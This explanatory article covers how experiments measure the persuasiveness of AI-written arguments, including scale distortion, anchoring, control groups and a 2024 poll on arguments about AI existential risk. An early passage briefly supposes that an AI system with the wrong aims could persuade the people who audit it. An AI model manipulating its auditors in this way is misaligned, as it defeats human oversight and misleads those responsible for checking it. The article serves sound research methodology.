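# Measurement artifacts in experiments on how persuasive AI-generated arguments are

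## What does an experiment on AI persuasion measure?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write an argument for almost any position and then defend it in conversation. To test how well such arguments work, researchers recruit paid participants online, show them a text or have them talk to a chatbot, and ask how much they agree with a statement, often a political one. The main result is usually a single number, the amount by which the message changed participants' answers.

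Governments want these numbers so that they can identify the real risks and base safeguards on evidence instead of speculation. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gives this purpose in its *How do AI models persuade?*. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) says that AI developers are among those who warn of the disruption highly persuasive systems could cause. Developers also face a risk in their own work, since a system with the wrong aims could persuade the people who audit it.

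### The effect is a comparison

The persuasion effect of a message is the difference between people's average answer after the message and what that average would have been without it. This effect is hard to measure because the second average describes something that did not happen.

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, describes the difficulty using notation he credits to the statistician Donald Rubin. Y(t) is the answer a person gives after the message, and Y(c) is the answer the same person would have given at that moment without it. The effect on that person is Y(t) − Y(c). Each participant either sees the message or does not, so one of the two answers is always missing and nobody can calculate the difference. Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

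An experiment can't observe both Y(t) and Y(c) for the same person, but it can estimate the average difference between them. The average of Y(t) − Y(c) over a population equals the average of Y(t) minus the average of Y(c), so the two averages can come from different people. One group sees the message and a control group does not. Participants must be assigned to these groups at random. If they chose for themselves whether to talk to the chatbot, those who chose it might have held more favorable views from the start, and the difference between the groups would combine that initial difference with the effect of the message. Random assignment is independent of participants' views, so in large groups the control group's average approximates what the treated group's average would have been without the message.

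An average persuasion effect of 10 percentage points (pp, units on a 0–100 scale) could mean that everybody moved by 10, or that one person in five moved by 50 and nobody else moved. The effect also depends on what the control group does. Holland stresses that a cause has an effect only relative to another cause, so the same chat may well have one effect compared with no message and a different one compared with a leaflet.

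### What goes into an answer

The persuasion effect concerns answers, and an answer is not the same thing as a belief. It helps to write it as a sum:

answer = belief + use of the scale + random error

Suppose a survey asks Ines, an invented respondent, how far she supports closing her city's centre to private cars, from 0 (strongly oppose) to 100 (strongly support). An ideal instrument would put her support at 60. Ines habitually answers 5 points too high, but this time she also lets go of the slider 3 points too early, so she records 62. She then talks to a chatbot, answers again and records 72. There are three possible explanations for this 10-point rise.

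| | Belief | Use of the scale | Random error | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the chat | 60 | +5 | −3 | 62 |
| After: the argument convinced her | 70 | +5 | −3 | 72 |
| After: she reads the scale differently | 60 | +15 | −3 | 72 |
| After: the slider slipped | 60 | +5 | +7 | 72 |

If the argument convinced her, the chatbot perhaps told her something new about exhaust fumes near schools. With scale distortion, her opinion hasn't changed, but she reads the scale differently. The chatbot has described people who want a six-lane road through the market square, and compared with them she feels like a strong supporter, so she gives the same opinion a higher number. If the slider slipped, her thumb landed in a different place, but neither her opinion nor her reading of the scale changed.

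We can't tell from Ines's two numbers which of these explanations is right. Comparing groups solves part of the problem. Random errors go in both directions and largely cancel in an average over many people. Habits such as Ines's extra 5 points are about equally common in two randomly formed groups, so subtracting one group's average from the other's removes them. But it doesn't remove a change in scale use caused by the message, because that change occurs only among people who saw the message. It also doesn't remove a demand effect, in which participants guess what the researchers want and adjust their answers accordingly. Both are counted in the measured persuasion effect, and a larger sample only makes the estimate of that total more precise.

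The sum is a simplification. People also stretch or squeeze the scale, and nobody can answer above 100.

### Three designs on one set of numbers

Suppose eight people answer the question about cars. Four of them, chosen at random, read an argument for the closure, and the other four read something unrelated. The invented numbers below assume that the argument raises answers by 8 points on average, and that reconsidering the question raises everyone's answers by another 3 points between the start and end of the session.

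| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Message group | 30, 45, 55, 70 (average 50) | 44, 54, 68, 78 (average 61) |
| Control group | 35, 50, 60, 71 (average 54) | 40, 51, 65, 72 (average 57) |

**Asking only afterwards, with a control group.** The researcher sees only the right-hand column and reports 61 − 57 = 4, half the true effect. The control group happened to start out 4 points more favourable, which the researcher can't know without first answers. This error is due to chance. It could just as easily have gone the other way, and such errors tend to shrink as the groups grow. If answers have a standard deviation (roughly, their typical distance from the average) of 25 points, two groups of 1,000 people leave a standard error of about 1.1 points. The researcher can then attribute any difference well beyond that margin to the message. This design needs a great many participants. Clifford,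 Sheagley and Piston (2021) observe in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* that it is the most common design in political science.

**If the researcher asks before and after but has no control group**, only the top row is available, and the result is 61 − 50 = 11. Differences in starting opinion don't matter, because each person is compared with themselves, but the 11 points include the 3 points of second thoughts. More participants would make the estimate more precise but would not remove those 3 points. The researcher can attribute the 11 points to everything that happened between the two questions, but can't say how much the argument contributed.

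Comparisons of this kind work for light switches, which are Holland's own example. When someone flicks the switch and the lamp goes on, everyone agrees about the cause. The inference rests on two assumptions. Temporal stability means that the outcome without the cause would be the same whenever it was measured. Causal transience means that the earlier condition and its measurement do not affect the later outcome. Both assumptions hold for a lamp, but both may fail for a person who has just put a number on an opinion, perhaps for the first time. And where researchers recruit people because their first answers were extreme, later answers will also tend to move towards the average through random error alone, an effect called regression to the mean.

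**Asking before and after, with a control group,** lets the researcher subtract the control group's change from the message group's: 11 − 3 = 8. This removes the effects of the uneven start and the second thoughts, so the researcher can attribute what remains to the message, give or take random error. The example was built to give exactly 8; results from eight real people would be less exact. Many researchers use a regression instead. They estimate how strongly first answers predict last answers, about 0.9 points for each point in this data set, and use that rate to correct the final difference for the uneven start: 4 + 0.9 × 4 = 7.6. The two calculations rarely differ by much in large samples.

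The first answers also make the estimate more precise. If first and last answers correlate at 0.8, the standard error falls from 1.1 points to about 0.7. A researcher who asks only afterwards would need 2,800 people in each group, instead of 1,000, to get the same precision.

An old worry about this design is that people who have committed themselves to a number will stick to it, so the first question weakens the message's effect. Clifford and colleagues tested this in six studies comparing the designs, and found that asking repeatedly tends to give the same results as asking once, with substantially better precision. Their studies did not involve half-hour conversations with a chatbot, so some doubt may remain. Still, the control group answers the first question too, so any effect the question has equally on both groups cancels out, and the question biases the result only if it changes how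 the message itself works.

### What researchers ask, and what they show

Researchers usually measure how much people agree with a statement, on a scale from 0 to 100 or one with five or seven steps. They can also ask for a probability, such as how likely some event is to happen by 2040, ask people to rate the argument itself, or observe what people do.

Experiments on AI persuasion measure different outcomes, which makes their results hard to compare. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) drew twelve estimates from seven studies that compared AI with human persuaders. Nine used five-point scales, two used a 101-point scale, and one used the share of people who went along with the persuader. Two of the nine were ratings of how effective the message seemed, known as perceived persuasiveness, which a person can rate highly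 without changing their view on the issue. Hölbling and colleagues used such ratings only when a study had no measure closer to belief or behaviour. They put the results on a common scale by dividing each difference by the standard deviation of the answers, so a difference of 10 points on a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 25 becomes 0.4. The results then have the same units, but a rating of an argument still doesn't measure a change of view.

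Percentage points are easy to misread because they mean something different when an experiment measures actions rather than attitudes. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), chatbots urged British adults to sign real petitions, and the researchers counted only people who completed the form on a separate website. Signing rose by 12.8 points in one study and 19.7 in the other, compared with people who had chatted about something neutral. That is roughly 13 or 20 more signatures per hundred participants. On an attitude scale, a point is a distance along the scale, so attitudes can shift by 10 points without anyone changing sides.

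The choice of outcome can also change which message looks best. In the second petition study, a prompt that told the AI to rely on information about the issue was among the most effective for attitudes and the least effective for signatures. The correlation between effects on support for the petition and effects on signing it was only 0.18 across the eight strategies in that study, and 0.05 across fifteen conditions in the first study. With so few data points, the studies could easily have missed a moderate correlation, but their results don't justify using effects on attitudes to predict effects on signatures.

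The stimulus is either a fixed text or a live conversation. A fixed text is the same for everyone, and anyone can check it afterwards for a stray number or a loaded phrase. A conversation differs for every participant and depends partly on what they type, so the experiment tests a chatbot with its instructions. In conversation experiments, the control group usually gets a placebo conversation, a chat of similar form on an unrelated topic such as travel. *DeliberationBench* (2026) used one because merely talking to a chatbot might shift people's views about chatbots.

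### Current practice

The largest experiments so far combine most of these elements. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues in *Science* in December 2025, reports three studies conducted in Britain. Across the three studies, 19 language models argued for 707 political positions, and 42,357 people gave 76,977 responses. Many people took part more than once, though summaries often give the number of responses as the number of participants.

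Each participant answered three questions about one randomly assigned issue on 0–100 scales. One issue was a policy of cutting British carbon emissions to zero by 2050, even if this made food, fuel and housing more expensive. Participants said whether they opposed or supported it, whether it "would be a bad idea" and whether it "would have good consequences". The researchers reversed the second item in scoring. Averaging three items reduces random error, and reversing one also removes part of the effect of a person's tendency to choose high numbers. If someone adds 6 points to every answer, two items rise and one falls, so the average rises by 2 points instead of 6.

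Participants then explained their view in writing and were randomly assigned to groups. Most talked with a model instructed to persuade them and not to mention that goal. These conversations could last between two and ten turns, and averaged seven turns and nine minutes. A smaller group read a fixed 200-word message. The control group mostly chatted with a model about a harmless subject such as dogs, cats or working from home. It made up a fifth of participants in the first study and a twentieth in the others. Everyone then answered the same three questions again.

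The persuasion effect is the difference between the average final answers of the treated and control groups, adjusted by regression for first answers. It was 11.76 percentage points (pp) for conversations with the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 10.51 pp for GPT-4.5 and 9.05 pp for Grok-3. Fixed messages moved people by 6.1 pp when GPT-4o wrote them and by 6.9 pp when GPT-4.5 did, and conversation added 2.94 and 3.60 pp, respectively. The back-and-forth may not account for all of this difference, since a nine-minute conversation also contains more argument than a 200-word message.

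Between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants dropped out after random assignment, at somewhat different rates across conditions, which can make the groups less comparable. Hackenburg and colleagues replaced the missing final answers with the answers those participants gave before the message, assuming it had not changed their views, and the main results held. This check is possible only if a study asks for participants' views before they see the message.

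Second thoughts, answering twice and the novelty of chatting with a machine cannot explain the 11.76 percentage point difference, because the people who talked about dogs experienced all three. The difference between the groups was that only the other participants had a partner who argued for one side of the issue. If those arguments led people to read the scale differently or to guess which answer would please the researchers, the 11.76 points include those effects too. Some participants could guess more easily, because those who returned for a later study had already read a debriefing that explained the research aims.

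## How did one small poll produce results its authors could not interpret?

In 2024 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, and Nathan Young collected ten arguments that AI could wipe out humanity or leave it powerless, then gave members of the American public one argument each to read. People wrote the arguments, so the poll did not directly measure how persuasive AI is. But its problems came from the questions, the answer formats and a number in one of the texts, and would have been the same if AI had written the arguments.

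Grace reported the results that September in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, describing the poll as casual and scrappy, without careful analysis or error checking. The poll can't settle much, but it is a good source of hypotheses because Grace also published the results that made no sense.

### What people read and answered

About 570 people took part in four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. AI Impacts recruited them through Positly, an online service that finds survey participants, and recalled requiring only that they be in America.

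Each person first estimated how likely very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, is to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. Some typed a number, some moved a slider and some clicked a button showing a range. They then read either one of the ten arguments or a control text about AI and music. Next they said whether they understood the text, what they thought of it and how compelling it was on a scale from 1 to 5. Finally they answered the first question again and could add further thoughts.

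The arguments were short. In AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, the argument about catastrophic tools has four steps: some technologies other than AI would endanger humanity if anyone developed them, AI will speed up their development, AI will also give more people access to them, and therefore AI endangers humanity. Some participants also saw counterarguments below the arguments. In the list, one counterargument about catastrophic tools is that developing a terrible technology doesn't make its use highly likely.

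### Small movements in both directions

The average first answer was 24% and the median 11%, so a minority of very worried people pulled the average up. In the main round, which had no counterarguments, 65% of participants gave the same answer twice, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. Across the ten real arguments, the average answer rose by about 1.3%, presumably percentage points.

If the texts had no effect and people changed their answers at random, rises and falls would be about equally common. Roughly 175 of the 500 people changed their answer, and chance alone would produce a split as uneven as 100 to 75 about one time in fifteen, so this is weak evidence that the texts raised answers at all. The evidence for the ranking of individual arguments is even weaker, because if Grace and Young divided people evenly, each text had about 45 readers, of whom perhaps 16 changed their answer.

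When participants saw counterarguments, 21 lowered their answer, 7 raised it and 12 kept it. This first confused Grace and Young, because many of the people who lowered their answer also called the argument fairly compelling. They now attribute the drop to the counterarguments, since answers rose overall in the two rounds without them. A reader of the AI Impacts blog suspected that the mere existence of a counterargument lowers people's answers, and suggested printing a reply after each one. But the counterarguments may simply have been persuasive, since someone who has seen films about machines taking over may never have heard the objections before. The rounds also had different participants, and other differences between rounds could have contributed.

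A later survey helps interpret the main round. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked an audience at Harvard a similar question before and after an hour-long event on the dangers of AI. Soares, who is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and argues that advanced AI threatens human extinction, gave a short talk. Kestin then raised counterarguments in conversation with him, and the audience asked questions.

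| | Raised their answer | Lowered it | Kept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poll, with counterarguments | 7 | 21 | 12 |
| Poll, main round | about 100 | about 75 | about 325 |
| Harvard event | 29 | 6 | 54 |

Nearly the same share of people kept their answer at Harvard (61%) as in the main round of the poll (65%), but at Harvard almost all the changes were upward. The balance between rises and falls is therefore a better guide to how persuasive a message is than the number of people who change their answer. Even that balance doesn't show how much of the shift at Harvard the arguments caused, because the audience had chosen to come, there was no control group, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt social pressure to report a higher risk.

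### The argument from expert opinion

The argument from expert opinion was the least effective text at raising probabilities. Grace found this interesting because people constantly use the argument in public. The argument is that AI researchers, forecasters and a few other groups are best placed to judge the risk, and that the median members of these groups often put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on extinction or something similar.

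The median first answer was 11%, so more than half of all participants started above 5%. A reader of the AI Impacts blog guessed that people first give a higher number than they believe, then shift towards the 5% in the text, which acts as a numeric anchor. The reader doubted the first answers because the world would look quite different if the typical person really expected a one-in-nine chance of extinction. Even a weak anchor could produce a bigger change than the average rise from the real arguments. If every answer moved a tenth of the way towards 5%, the average would fall from 24% to about 22%.

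Another reader thought it obvious that people who had said more than 5% would lower their answers. Participants may have done so because they believed the experts, which is sensible for someone who said 20% and then learned that the experts say 5%. If so, the argument worked, but the poll counted its success as a failure.

A third possibility is that respondents distrusted experts. Grace and Young had also posted their list on LessWrong, a forum where many people follow AI closely, and expert opinion came last there too when readers voted on which arguments they found compelling. In the comments on *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, some objected that AI researchers have a poor record of predicting their own field. Others complained that the argument gives no reasons a reader could examine. These commenters knew the subject well, so their objections may not explain why members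 of the public lowered their probability estimates.

The explanations make somewhat different predictions: if the 5% figure drew answers toward it, people who started below 5% should have moved up, whereas distrust would give them no reason to. Grace published the individual responses, so anyone can check, but only some of the 45 or so people who read this text will have started that low, and most people didn't change their answers. Even a clear pattern wouldn't separate anchoring from learning, because both bring answers closer to 5%. Some argument also had to come last, so this one's position may not need a special explanation.

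It isn't certain which number participants saw. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024), dated 13 August, gives the experts' figure as "0.4% to 5%", while the version of the list from two days later gives only the 5%. Any participants who saw the range had a lower anchor and a lower expert estimate to learn from.

### The control text about music

Grace and Young used the same line to introduce every text, including the control, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity. The control argued only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It raised probabilities less than eight of the ten real arguments did, but was rated more compelling than eight of the ten.

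Grace called this a bit of a blow to the idea that arguments are more compelling than random noise and that the public can tell the difference. One reader suggested a simpler explanation, that the text is a pretty good argument that AI will contribute to music. A participant who rated it highly for that reason answered the question correctly and had no reason to worry more about extinction. Others may have read the alarming first line and skimmed the rest. A few may have felt that machines taking over music would be a kind of disempowerment.

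The ranking may mean little, because all eleven texts had average ratings between 2 and 3. If individual ratings typically lay about 1.2 points from their text's average, the standard error for a text with 45 readers would be nearly 0.2 points, enough to move it several places up or down. A text placed at random in the list has a 27% chance of landing in the top three and the same chance of landing in the bottom three.

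The music readers can still serve as a control group. AI Impacts gives an average rise of 1.3 points, without subtracting the change among the music readers. If their answers rose by 1 point, for example, the persuasion effect of the real arguments would be only 0.3 points. The subtraction would also remove any effect of the opening line, since everyone read it.

One reader concluded from the poll that convincingness ratings are effectively meaningless but changes in probability are probably meaningful. However, those changes depended on how people entered their answers.

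### Sliders, buttons and text boxes

Before reading anything, people who answered with buttons gave substantially lower probabilities than people who used the slider or the text box. Young suggested that the buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers easier to think of and more socially acceptable, and Grace agreed. Someone who thinks extinction is a remote possibility might type 10% because 0.5% doesn't come to mind. The buttons may also have led people to give lower probabilities than they believed. Without an independent measure of belief, it is impossible to tell which format came closest to people's actual views.

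The way Grace and Young converted ranges to single numbers may account for part of the gap. To include the button answers in the average change, they replaced each range with roughly its geometric mean, the square root of the product of its two ends. The range 5–25% then counts as about 11%, although its midpoint is 15%. If they compared starting answers using the same conversion, it made the button answers look lower.

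Answers moved much more in both directions with the slider. Grace attributes this to random error, like the slip of Ines's thumb, because it's hard to hit the same number again if you don't remember it. She was more surprised that people changed their answers about as often with buttons as with the text box, since a button covering a range as wide as 5–25% ought to hide most small changes of mind.

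The text box may also hide small changes of opinion, because a person who typed 10 the first time can remember it and type it again even if their view has shifted slightly. Buttons can make a small change look large. If someone moves from 6% to 4%, they cross from one range into the next, and the conversion turns those 2 points into a fall of about 9. Kestin and Soares had a similar difficulty with their seven ranges, where a move to the next range could represent 5 points near the ends of the scale or 20 in the middle.

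The lower starting answers could also have affected how far people moved. A commenter on *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* wanted to measure an argument's force in odds, because equally strong evidence moves people by different numbers of percentage points depending on where they start. Evidence that doubles the odds moves someone from 50% to 67%, but someone at 2% only to about 4%. People using the buttons might therefore have shown smaller changes even if the arguments persuaded them just as much.

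Comparing the people who read about music across the three formats would show how much each format shifts answers without a real argument. But an even split would leave only about 15 of them per format, far too few for a reliable comparison.

### From 26% to 0%

One participant rated how compelling an argument was as 4 out of 5 and lowered their probability from 26% to 0%. In a written comment that is hard to follow, they seem to say that some people fear AI will turn out badly but most expect it to do good.

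Taken at face value, the comment suggests that the answer fell because the participant thought about the subject for a minute and sided with the optimists. Counterarguments could also explain the fall. Grace had the impression that baffling combinations like this one were more common in the first round, which had counterarguments, than in the fourth, which had none. Or the participant may have made a mistake. Few people would type 26, so they were probably using the slider, and if it started at 0 and they left it alone the second time, it would have recorded this answer.

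The question may also have confused respondents. One reader said they would have found it difficult to answer because "substantially disempowered" could describe many outcomes far less bad than extinction. Another pointed out that people in reasoning experiments often get confused about probabilities, and suggested a scale from 0 to 10 with a description at each end. The word "compelling" is unclear too. A reader of the ten arguments on the AI Impacts blog complained that the list didn't distinguish between a catastrophe being possible and being likely. Someone can find an argument compelling because it shows that a catastrophe is possible, and still think the catastrophe very improbable. That would explain why a respondent might give a high rating and a low probability, but it wouldn't explain a fall of 26 points.

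Some answers were bound to look contradictory. Suppose that a quarter of the 500 people in the main round rated the argument 4 or 5, and that ratings were unrelated to how people's answers changed. Then 15% of those 125 people, about 19, would have rated the argument highly and still lowered their answer. Grace and Young asked participants what they thought of the argument, but not why they had changed their answer.

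## What does a number inside an argument do to the answer?

The argument from expert opinion included a figure of 5%, and participants read it just before answering in percent. Suppose Tomas, an invented participant, first answers 20%, reads the figure and then answers 15%. He may have learned from the experts' opinion. If he gives it half as much weight as his own, he should move a third of the way from 20% to 5%, which takes him to 15%. Or the number may have pulled his belief towards it without telling him anything, as a lottery number might, which psychologists call anchoring. It could also be scale distortion, where Tomas is as worried as before but gives a lower answer because 20% now sounds large next to 5%.

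All three can produce the same 15%, and a comparison with a control group that never saw the number can't show which one did. The difference affects what researchers can conclude. If Tomas learned, the argument persuaded him with evidence. If the number anchored him, his belief changed, but any text containing the same number might have changed it as much. If he only reads the scale differently, he hasn't been persuaded.

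### A rigged wheel of fortune

In the best-known demonstration of anchoring, participants could not have learned anything about the answer from the number they saw. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the experiment in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at either 10 or 65, asked participants whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who had seen 10 and 45% among people who had seen 65. This 20-point gap was a little over a third of the 55-point gap between the anchors. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that people start from the number they are given, adjust away from it and stop too soon.

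Hundreds of experiments have tested anchoring. Schley and Weingarten (2025) combined 2,601 results in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, about half of which compared a high anchor with a low one. The average effect was 0.825 standard deviations, and it stayed large after they corrected for journals' tendency to publish striking results. On a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 25, that would be about 21 points, well above the 11.76 points that the most persuasive chatbot achieved in the experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues.

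A number inside an argument probably affects answers less than this. Answers usually differ more between a high and a low anchor than between one anchor and none. The standard procedure also makes people compare the quantity with the anchor before they answer, which an argument doesn't do. Schley and Weingarten found smaller effects, or none, when people just came across a number, when the number measured something else, and when it was random. An earlier version of their paper, *50 Years of Anchoring*, includes a new experiment with 1,968 people, in which numbers that measured something else again had less effect. Results also vary by field. *Anchoring in economics*, which combines 53 studies of what people would pay for something or accept in exchange for it, reports a moderate effect, smaller than the early studies found.

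The weaker effect of random numbers suggests that some of what researchers call anchoring is really learning. When a survey asks whether a quantity is above or below 65, people may reasonably suspect that the researcher chose 65 because it is near the truth, but they have no reason to suspect this of a number spun on a wheel. The experts' 5% is about the quantity being estimated and comes from people who might know, so it should have more influence than a random number, and much of that extra influence would be legitimate.

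### Has the belief moved, or the scale?

The psychologists Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack explain anchoring differently from Tversky and Kahneman, but their explanation also involves a change of belief. When people consider whether a recession is more than 80% likely, they look for reasons why it might be. Those reasons are still on their minds when they make their own estimate. This would explain why an anchor for the height of the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin strongly affected estimates of its height but affected estimates of its width much less. Another proposal, in *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018), is that people avoid adjustments that feel extreme.

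Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon argued in 2012 that considering a number often doesn't change what people believe about the quantity they are estimating. Someone might estimate that a giraffe weighs 1,000 pounds. If they first consider a small number of pounds, 1,000 feels like a lot, so they write down a lower number even though they imagine a giraffe of the same size. In Frederick and Mochon's experiments, first considering a number changed later answers on the same scale, but not related judgments on similar scales.

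In *Anchoring without scale distortion*, Štěpán Bahník put twelve questions about other values on the same scale between the anchor and the estimate. The anchor still had a robust effect, while the last value people considered before estimating had little effect. Scale distortion can't easily explain this result, although other theories can. If an anchor only changed how people read the scale at that moment, the later values should soon have displaced its effect.

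The evidence is less clear on what else an anchor changes. Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Mandel and Rinott (2025), in *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)*, used anchors to change beliefs and see how those beliefs affect other judgments. In one experiment, Israelis said whether the chance of a recession in the next quarter was above or below either 10% or 80%, then gave their own estimate. The high anchor raised the average estimate by 16 percentage points compared with the low one. Participants then answered questions about unemployment and their household's finances, some in percent and some in words.

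The answers in percent moved as expected. For each percentage point that the anchors added to the estimated chance of a recession, people's forecast for national unemployment rose by about half a point and their estimate of their own risk of unemployment by about a quarter of a point. But expected unemployment hardly changed when people answered in words, on a five-step scale from "strongly increase" to "strongly decrease".

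That is odd, because participants who thought a recession more likely generally chose gloomier words. If the 16-point shift from the anchors had come with the usual change in words, the average verbal answer would have moved by more than a fifth of a step. The estimated movement was less than a hundredth of a step. A fifth may be too much to expect, because some people are gloomy about everything, which would exaggerate the usual link between the two answers. Still, scale distortion would predict that anchors change people's percentages but not their words.

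Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues reject scale distortion for two reasons. First, the effect lasted. When they asked 895 of the participants again, without anchors, an average of 8.8 days later, the gap in recession estimates was still 4.7 points. A momentary reading of the scale is unlikely to last that long, though a few people may have remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. Second, anchors for one topic did not affect estimates on unrelated topics. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the unrelated estimate in the second round of experiments was in shekels, so a distorted percentage scale would not have affected it. In the first round, one unrelated estimate concerned the effectiveness of the flu vaccine, presumably in percent, but the recession anchors of 5% and 40% moved recession estimates by only 3.5 points, so there was very little distortion to carry over.

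Together, these experiments suggest that anchoring has a lasting effect, but that researchers who measure it only in the same units as the anchor will overestimate how much people's thinking has changed.

### When an anchor changes a later choice

Someone might object that none of this matters if the anchor changes what people do, because an argument that changes people's actions has influenced them, whatever the mental process.

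Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues ran an experiment that seems to support the objection. They asked participants whether the average household's yearly donation to charity was above or below either 120 or 12,000 shekels. Those who saw the higher number gave estimates about 5.5 times as high. Participants then said how much they would donate if they won 100,000 shekels, and those who had seen the higher number offered about 1.6 times as much. A similar experiment with new participants also found an effect on intended donations.

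The anchor and the intended donation were both amounts in shekels, so a large number could have raised the donation directly, or made a gift of a few hundred shekels look small, without changing anyone's view of what other households give. Participants also didn't donate any actual money. A better test would use an action that has no units, such as signing a petition, which Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues counted. If a high number led more people to sign, scale distortion could not explain the effect.

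Whether an anchor's effect counts as an artifact depends on what question the experiment was meant to answer. If an anchor reliably produces signatures, that is real influence in a study of whether AI systems can change what people do, and it is worrying because it works on people who have learned nothing. It is still an artifact in a study of whether AI-written *arguments* are persuasive, because the argument around the number may have contributed nothing.

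### How an argument for concern can seem to backfire

Whether a number in an argument raises or lowers the average answer depends on the audience's initial answers. Suppose three people put the chance of extinction at 2%, 11% and 40%. They read that experts say 5%, and each moves a third of the way towards that figure. Their answers become 3%, 9% and about 28.3%, so the average drops from 17.7% to 13.4%. A researcher who expected the argument to make people more concerned would conclude that it had backfired.

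There is a simple rule behind this. If everyone moves the same fraction *w* of the way towards a number *a*, then

change in average answer = *w* × (*a* − average starting answer)

Here the change is ⅓ × (5 − 17.7), a fall of about 4.2 points. The same sentence has quite different effects on other audiences.

| Starting answers | After reading "5%" | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, 11%, 40% | 3%, 9%, 28.3% | falls from 17.7% to 13.4% |
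| 0.5%, 1%, 3% | 2%, 2.3%, 3.7% | rises from 1.5% to 2.7% |
| 1%, 2%, 40% | 2.3%, 3%, 28.3% | falls from 14.3% to 11.2% |

In the last row, two of the three people become more worried, but the average still falls because the person who started at 40% has much further to move down. Changing the experts' number also changes the average. If they had said 20%, the first group's average would have risen by about 0.8 points. Someone comparing two chatbots could therefore find one more persuasive merely because it quoted a higher figure.

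The rule works for learning as well as anchoring, since Tomas also moved a fixed fraction of the way. *Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2021) gives an example from economics in which the information was true and useful. Researchers told people where their household stood in the income distribution. Some had placed themselves too high and others too low, so the information moved them in opposite directions and much of the change cancelled out in the average. Haaland and colleagues recommend asking for people's beliefs beforehand, so that researchers can predict which way each person should move.

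Real people don't all move by the same fraction. When Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues gave new participants one of 51 anchors between 0% and 100%, the average recession estimate was about 43% for every anchor from 0% to 40%. Answers were most sensitive to anchors between 40% and 55%, which were close to what people already believed. The researchers suggest that people adjusted further from an anchor when it was further from their own belief. Someone who starts at 40% may likewise dismiss a figure of 5%, because it is too remote to anchor them or because they don't believe experts who say it. In the example, if the person at 40% didn't move, the average would fall by only a third of a point.

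### Numbers in the answer form

The response format can contain anchors too. In *Anchoring Effects in the Elicitation of Multidimensional Beliefs*, Lergetporer, Rittmannsberger and colleagues (2025) asked 3,942 German adults how much the government spends each year on culture, defence, public safety, education and social security. The group that saw no figures rated their confidence at 2.5 out of 7 on average and put social security spending at 55 billion euros, when the true figure was 227 billion.

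For the other groups, the form already showed the correct amount for one of the five areas. People who saw the 227 billion for social security gave higher estimates for everything else, and people who saw the 95 billion for education did too, but to a lesser extent. Those who saw the 27 billion for defence gave lower estimates for everything except culture. The ranking of the areas hardly changed. People seem to have learned from the figure roughly how large the numbers ought to be, but little about which areas cost more than others.

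Some of this was sensible, because a person who learns that defence costs 27 billion euros can rule out a culture budget of 300 billion. Estimates were also less often wildly wrong when the form showed a figure. Haaland and colleagues recommend such reference points for unfamiliar quantities because they can reduce random error. But the two higher figures increased the average error, since they led people to overestimate spending in areas where it is low. The figures also shifted some views on what the government *should* spend, so an anchor in one question can affect the answers to another question that contains no number.

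The forms used in persuasion experiments also contain anchors. The button ranges in the AI Impacts poll may have acted as anchors, and Haaland and colleagues note that the way a question divides up the possible outcomes typically influences the beliefs people state. Instructions may include an example, such as "if you think there is a one in ten chance, enter 10". A slider handle that starts at 50 gives everyone a number to adjust from. But people who are unsure tend to give probabilities near 50% anyway, so a cluster of answers there doesn't prove that the handle caused it.

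Because both groups in an experiment use the same form, subtracting one group's change from the other's removes the shift in the level of the answers, but not the effect on how far they move. Suppose a slider starting at 50 pulls every answer a third of the way towards 50. Someone whose belief rises from 10% to 19% will answer about 23% before the argument and 29% after it, so a change of 9 points becomes a change of 6. Two studies of the same argument could then report different persuasion effects because their sliders started in different places, or because one had no slider. Researchers can measure the pull by starting the handle at a random position for each participant and checking whether the answers follow it. They can also hide the handle until the participant clicks on the line.

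### How economists check for anchoring

Economists often face this problem in information experiments. They might tell some people the official inflation rate and then ask what inflation those people expect. The answer is in the same units as the information, and many respondents had no firm opinion beforehand. Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia (2017), in *Inflation Expectations, Learning, and Supermarket Prices*, found that people in places with low inflation hold much weaker beliefs about the inflation rate. Weak beliefs are easy to change with good information, and presumably with an arbitrary number too. Few members of the public can have a firm belief about the probability of human extinction.

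The most direct remedy, which Haaland and colleagues recommend, is to show some participants a number that carries no information and measure how far it moves their answers. Cavallo and colleagues were among the first to do this. For the argument about expert opinion, one group could read that experts say 5%, another could read the same text without the figure and then consider a 5% that a computer had picked at random, and a third could read the text with no number. If the experts' figure lowered the average answer by 4 points compared with no number, and the random one lowered it by 1, then 1 point of the experts' effect might seem to come from anchoring and 3 from learning.

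That would probably underestimate the effect of anchoring. Schley and Weingarten found that random numbers anchor people less than other numbers do, and an expert's figure may prompt people to look for reasons it could be right in a way that a random number doesn't. The 1 point is therefore better read as a minimum. But if the random number had no effect in a large sample, a researcher could be fairly confident that anchoring was not the main explanation.

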